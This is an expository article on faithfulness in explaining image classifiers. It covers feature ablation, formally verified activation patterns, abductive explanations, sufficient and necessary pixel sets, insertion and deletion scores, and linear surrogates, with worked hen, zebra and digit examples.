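Suppose ablating a set of features common in hen photographs removes the label "hen" from most of them, while ablating matched control features removes it from far fewer. The network depends on the set, but the set alone may not be enough to produce the label. Lim and colleagues tested this by keeping only a class's top latents, although they needed the correct label to choose which ones to keep. Identifying the set also doesn't show how the network combines its features, so two networks that both use "comb and beak" could label a hen with a hidden beak differently.

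### Applying a class list to one photograph

A list of features made from many photographs describes what usually supports a label. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) call an explanation of a whole class global and an explanation of one image local. A global list can fail to explain the classification of a single image in several ways.

A photograph may be unusual, like the ten zebra photographs without an active stripes feature. An analyst explaining the classification of one photograph should therefore report whether that photograph lost its label, as well as the necessity rate for the class.

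If a network mislabels a photograph of a hen beside a pond as "duck", the hen list describes evidence for a label the network didn't give. The duck list may contain bill, feathers and water, but only feathers and water are active in this photograph. We can't tell from other images labelled "duck" whether those two features were enough for the network to give this one that label.

Two classes may also share the listed features. Suppose feathers add 4 to both the hen and the duck score, a comb adds 1 to the hen score, the duck score includes a constant term of 0.5, and the teapot score is always 3.

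| Features left in place | Hen | Duck | Teapot | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers and comb | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | Hen |
| Comb only | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | Teapot |
| Feathers only | 4 | 4.5 | 3 | Duck |

Both features are necessary, but feathers explain why the label isn't "teapot" and the comb explains why it isn't "duck". The analyst can tell these roles apart by recording the new label after each ablation instead of only counting how often the original label is lost.

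Kelly and Chockler (2025) do this with pixels in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. In one example, ResNet-50 correctly labels a picture of a colobus monkey. When they mask the pixels that the label depends on, the network classifies the picture as a guenon, another monkey. They infer that the network uses the muzzle to tell the two apart. A list of features common to colobus monkeys might well contain mostly features that guenons share.

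### Activation patterns that guarantee a label

The strongest case for counting comes from formal verification. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* derives a pattern for each class from the class frequencies of its neurons. If $f_c(j)$ is the share of the class's training images on which neuron $j$ has a positive output, the pattern consists of

$$A_c = \{j : f_c(j) \geq \delta\}, \qquad D_c = \{j : f_c(j) \leq 1-\delta\}$$

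An image fits the pattern if every neuron in $A_c$ is active on it and every neuron in $D_c$ is inactive. Unlike a list of common features, the pattern counts the inactivity of certain neurons as evidence and specifies how to combine its conditions, since all of them must hold at once.

With $\delta = 1$, the pattern contains only neurons that were in the same state on every training image of the class. Lowering $\delta$ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images fit it. The table shows how many test images of handwritten digits fit the patterns for the digits 0 and 1.

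| $\delta$ | 0s that fit (of 980) | Other digits that fit | 1s that fit (of 1,135) | Other digits that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 | 126 | 0 |

At $\delta = 0.90$, each neuron in the pattern for 0 is in its expected state on at least 90% of the training 0s, but only 11% of the test 0s fit the whole pattern. In any list ranked by class frequency, features that are each common in the class may not often occur together. For example, if ten latents are each active on 90% of hen photographs and are independent of one another, all ten are active on only about 35% of the photographs.

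A program called Marabou then checks whether the pattern guarantees the label. Writing $F_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$, it tries to prove that

$$F_c(x) - F_k(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } k \neq c \text{ and every } x \text{ that fits the pattern}$$

Fixing neuron states makes this easier, because the verifier can treat a ReLU neuron as a linear function once its state is known.

The proof succeeded for the digit 1 with $\delta = 0.99$. The network labels every possible image that fits the pattern as a 1, and the pattern covers 84% of the 1s in the test set. Before this, verifiers mostly proved that a label stays the same under small changes to a known image. In this dataset, even the most similar images of the same digit differ by more than the largest change in the standard verification benchmarks, so such proofs cover no new images.

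The guarantee concerns the network's label, which can be wrong. One test image that people labelled 7 fits the verified pattern for 1, so the network is certain to classify it as a 1. This is an advantage when explaining errors.

The neuron states shared by every training example of a class ($\delta = 1$) were not enough to rule out all the other labels. Even for small changes to one image of a 1, the verifier could rule out only two of the nine. For any two digits, the researchers could also construct an input that fit both patterns. With $\delta = 0.99$, they proved that no input fits two patterns. The difference came from neurons that were in their usual state on nearly all, but not all, of a class's training images.

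The method doesn't yet extend far beyond digits. In a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, no pattern existed at $\delta = 1$. The researchers checked this network only on images close to a given photograph and against only one alternative label. With the largest changes they allowed and $\delta = 0.90$, they verified three of seven photographs.

### Finding the smallest pattern that works

The pattern for the digit 0 at $\delta = 0.99$ fixes 751 of the network's 1,024 neurons, too many for anyone to read as an explanation. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* searches for neurons that a pattern does not need. Its basic search releases one neuron at a time, allowing it to be active or inactive, and uses the verifier to check whether the guarantee still holds. If it does, the neuron stays released.

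This takes one verifier call per neuron. A faster search releases random groups of neurons. Another starts from adversarial images and keeps the neurons whose state on an image conflicts with the class pattern, since only those neurons can exclude the image. The table gives the results for the digit 0.

| Pattern | Neurons fixed | Verifier calls | Test 0s covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| From frequencies alone | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
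| One neuron at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| Random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Adversarial images | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

(The earlier paper's count gives 79% coverage for the first pattern.)

The search removed 271 neurons from the pattern, over a third of the original, each of which had been in its usual state on at least 99% of the training 0s. With fewer conditions to meet, the pattern covers more images and still guarantees the label. Frequency was a good way to find candidate neurons, but it couldn't show which ones were necessary for the guarantee.

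"Minimal" here means that the analyst can't release any remaining neuron without losing the guarantee. A class can have several minimal patterns, and the search finds only one. The result may also contain unnecessary neurons, because the search kept a neuron whenever the verifier took more than five minutes to decide.

The guarantee can need a neuron even if ablating that neuron doesn't change a label. The neuron is needed if, once it is released, some conceivable image that meets the other conditions could get a different label. Ablation only tests whether the label of a particular photograph changes when the neuron's value is set to zero. Keeping the label the same for every conceivable image is much more demanding, and the image that breaks the guarantee may be noise.

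Verification is impractical for larger networks, so the patterns for VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, are estimates from the layers after its convolutional ones. Each pattern matched about 40% of its class's training images and none of the adversarial images tested. This supports the estimates but does not prove that they hold for other images.

### Sufficient sets for a single input

An activation pattern explains only the images that fit it. An abductive explanation starts from the specific input being classified. It is a minimal set $H$ of that input's values such that every input sharing them gets the same label.

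For a linear classifier, this is simple to check. Suppose that each input $x_j$ is 0 or 1, has a weight $w_j$ in the margin, and that $b$ is a constant. The lowest margin that any choice of the other inputs can produce is

$$m(H) = b + \sum_{j \in H} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin H} \min(0, w_j)$$

because the worst case switches off every free input that helps the label and switches on every one that hurts it. If $m(H)$ is positive, $H$ guarantees the label.

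In the zebra example, the margin was $0.5 \cdot \text{grass} + 3 \cdot \text{stripes} + 3 \cdot \text{crest} - 2$. Fixing either stripes or the crest alone guarantees a margin of at least 1, so the 60 zebras with both have two abductive explanations each. The ten zebras without active stripes have one, the crest, which the class-level procedure had discarded. For a horse with neither feature, the explanation is the absence of both, because if only one absence were fixed, the other feature could appear and change the label to "zebra".

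Testing against all values also helps when replacing features with a fixed value, such as zero, doesn't change the prediction. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that answers "yes" if its first input exceeds its second by more than 1, and ignores the third. When all three inputs are 1, the answer is "no". Replacing any of them with zero, separately or together, doesn't change that answer, so all three may get the same attribution score of zero. An abductive explanation would include the first two inputs and leave out the third, because fixing the first two guarantees the answer and fixing either one alone doesn't. The paper instead examines similar inputs and estimates how often changing a feature is both necessary and sufficient for a different prediction.

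In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) compute abductive explanations for graph networks whose scores are linear in the input features. They start with every word present in a paper and its neighbours in the citation graph, then try to release each in turn. One pass is enough, because releasing a word can only lower the worst-case margin. On the Cora citation network, the median explanation had 32 entries, each a particular word in a particular paper, and the largest had 2,426.

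Their guarantee covers deleting the other words present, but not adding new ones. Under the same restriction, classifying the animal as a horse would need no explanation, because stripes could not be added.

They then trained a decision tree on these local explanations to produce rules for whole classes. On Cora, 77 rules reproduced the network's label for 90.7% of test papers, but the rules no longer guarantee any label. The 90.7% may also overstate how well the rules predict the network's labels. The tree receives the contents of a paper's explanation, which the method computes for the label the network has already given, so the label influences the rules' input, as in Lim and colleagues' test.

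### Sufficient, necessary and complete pixels

An abductive explanation of an image classifier's decision would be a set of pixels that guarantees the label for every possible setting of the remaining pixels. This set would probably cover most of the image, since small adversarial changes can alter a label. Kelly and Chockler instead use definitions that refer to one chosen masking value. In each case, the set must be minimal.

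| Set of pixels | Condition |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | The image keeps its label when only these pixels are visible |
| Necessary | The image loses its label when these pixels are masked |
| Complete | Both of the above |
| 1-complete | Complete, and the visible pixels also give the original confidence |

A sufficient set provably becomes an abductive explanation if it has to work for all possible values of the other pixels. If those pixels are all set to one masking value, the guarantee covers only that masked image. A set can be sufficient when everything else is masked but insufficient when slightly more of the same picture is visible. In one example, a small part of a ladybug photograph was enough for the label "ladybug", but revealing at most 20 more of the original pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt, even though the network labels the complete photograph "ladybug".

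Even checking these conditions exactly is intractable in general, so Kelly and Chockler approximate the sets with a tool called ReX. ReX divides the image into four parts, tests which combinations keep the label, and subdivides the useful ones. After repeating this from different random divisions, it ranks the pixels and reveals them in order until the label appears. The whole calculation, including complete sets, takes about 6 seconds per image for ResNet-50 and 16 for the transformer Swin-T. The sets are only approximately minimal, but the analyst can confirm in one run that a set keeps the label.

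Across three networks, sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image, while reproducing the original confidence required about 53%. For example, ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A tiny sufficient set produced the same label with a confidence of only 0.04, which was still higher than for any other class. A complete set raised the confidence to about 0.76, and returning it to 0.6 required 82% of the image. Much of the picture evidently counted against the label, which a list of supporting features would leave out.

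An image can also contain several separate sufficient sets. Chockler and colleagues found four in one photograph of a starfish. If revealing more pixels never removes a label, a necessary set must overlap with all four, because the network could still use any one left intact. The same redundancy explains why ablating one feature at a time fails to reveal the roles of the hen's comb and beak. The ladybug is an exception to the assumption, but the reasoning explains why necessary sets often need to be larger than sufficient ones.

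Networks also differ in how much of an image they need. On ImageNet photographs, ReX's sufficient sets averaged 3.3% of the image for ResNet-50 and 16.9% for a vision transformer.

### Insertion and deletion scores

Most attribution methods rank all the pixels instead of selecting a set. Insertion and deletion scores test such a ranking at many set sizes. For an image with $d$ pixels, let $p_c$ be the network's probability for the label. Then

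$$\mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_c(\text{only the top } i \text{ visible}), \qquad \mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_c(\text{the top } i \text{ masked})$$

The insertion score tests sufficiency for one input, and high values are better. The deletion score tests necessity, and researchers usually prefer low values. In practice, they mask many pixels per step.

The best possible scores depend on how the network combines the evidence. Suppose a photograph has four regions, ranked comb, beak, grass and sky, and the probability of "hen" is 1 when the network has enough evidence and 0 otherwise.

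| Network | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Comb alone decides | 1 | 0 |
| Comb or beak is enough | 1 | 0.25 |
| Comb and beak are both needed | 0.75 | 0 |

No other ranking does better on either score for these networks, but perfect scores are possible only for the first network. A deletion score of 0.25 could result from a poor ranking or from a network that can reach the label in two ways.

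Chockler and colleagues make this argument with the starfish. ReX's ranking had an insertion score of 0.97 and a deletion score of 0.32, both divided by the network's original confidence. A photograph of a bison with one important region had a deletion score of 0.1. They conclude that deletion scores are a poor measure of quality, since the starfish ranking correctly marked all four regions.

The two scores can diverge widely, as their comparison of nine methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50 shows. GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values with gradients, had the best (lowest) deletion score, 0.10 against 0.34 for ReX. But its insertion score was worse, 0.65 against 1.11, and revealing pixels in its order took 29% of the image to recover the label, compared with 3% for ReX. (Scores can exceed 1 after the division because part of an image can give more confidence than the whole.) Masking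 scattered pixels may simply make an image unrecognisable, which would lower the deletion score without identifying what the label depended on.

Using a single ranking also assumes that the best sets of pixels are nested, meaning that the best set of $n$ pixels is always contained in the best set of $n+1$. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) show in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that one ranking can be optimal at every size if this holds, but they consider it unrealistic for many networks. For example, the best single region might be a comb, while the best pair is a beak and an eye that only work together.

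The scores also depend on the masking value. For the network ConvNeXt, Møller and colleagues subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score and got 0.47 for their own method when they masked with zeros and 0.26 when they masked by blurring. The three methods they compared ranked in the same order both ways, so comparisons between methods seem more stable than the scores.

### High scores from a different computation

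If insertion and deletion scores measured faithfulness, the best explanation would be the one that maximises them. Two groups have tried to maximise these scores directly, with different results.

Møller and colleagues trained a second network to produce rankings with good scores. It averaged 0.49 across four image classifiers, better than the other methods. After they randomised the classifier's weights, it gave rankings almost unrelated to the original ones. The explanations therefore depend on what the classifier has learned and don't just outline the object in the picture. But this doesn't show that they describe how the classifier uses what it has learned.

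Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised a separate ranking for each image by adjusting how much of each pixel to keep. Without further constraints, this gave an insertion score of 0.85 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compared with 0.57 for the best existing method they tested. The resulting maps looked like noise. On blank images, which contain nothing to explain, the method produced spurious attributions at a rate of 92–98%.

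They then compared the network's activations on the masked images with its activations on the originals. The unconstrained method changed the activations six times as much as versions that had to preserve them. Zhang and Mcmillan conclude that the masked images produced the right label through different feature detectors. A finely detailed mask can perhaps create textures that the network associates with the class. The visible pixels would then be sufficient for the label but reveal little about how the network classified the original.

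The deletion score would have been some warning, since the unconstrained method scored worst, or tied for worst, on all four combinations of network and dataset. But a method can improve both scores without matching the original computation exactly. The least restrictive constraint only stopped the optimisation from switching on neurons that were inactive on the original image. With this constraint, the method still reached an insertion score of 0.63, higher than that of every existing method, and only one existing method had a better deletion score.

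Preserving activations is also an imperfect standard. If the chicken wire in a hen photograph doesn't affect the network's label, a good mask can remove the wire, even though this changes the wire feature's activation. A large change in activations is a reason for suspicion, but it shows that the network reached the label differently only if the changed features affect the label.

The same problem applies to sets of internal features. The best circuits in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* kept most of the class score, but later layers might process their latents differently when everything else is removed. An analyst can check this by comparing both the labels and the later layers' activations before and after the ablation.

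### Reconstructing the output from the explanation

A sufficiency test leaves it to the network to combine the features. The surrogate that Kumar and Ahuja use to measure faithfulness combines them instead, with a linear rule that computes a score for every class $c$ from the concept activations $z_j$:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \sum_j w_{jc}\, z_j(x)$$

The rule has to be simple because a complex surrogate could itself perform most of the computation that the explanation is supposed to describe. It has to cover all classes because an account that predicts the hen score correctly but the duck score incorrectly can't explain why one score was higher than the other.

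They also tested the measure itself. Explanations made of random concepts should score as less faithful than real ones, but earlier surrogates failed this check. With the linear surrogate, many methods whose concepts looked convincing turned out to be unfaithful.

For a list of hen features, the analyst would fit such a rule and measure its error on new photographs, including atypical ones and ones the network misclassifies. The products $w_{jc} z_j$ would give each feature's contribution to the rule's score on a single photograph.

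A small error doesn't prove that the rule matches the network's mechanism. When two latents are always equally active, as the comb and wattle latents are, the rule may rely on one and the network on the other. Surrogates and ablations therefore work best together, with the analyst using the surrogate to predict each ablation's result before running it.

Another option is to build the network so that nobody has to guess the rule. In *FaCT* (2025), Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues propose an image classifier whose concepts are part of its computation. The classes share these concepts, and an analyst can trace each one back to the pixels that activated it and forward to its contribution to a class score. For a hen photograph, this would show how much the comb and the feathers added to both the hen and the duck score, without a separate surrogate. The researchers report competitive accuracy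 on ImageNet.

Tracing a concept's contribution doesn't show what would happen if the concept were missing, so testing whether it is necessary still requires ablation. The approach also explains only networks with this design. An analyst can't find out why an existing classifier labelled a photograph "hen" by training a different network, even if it gives the same label.
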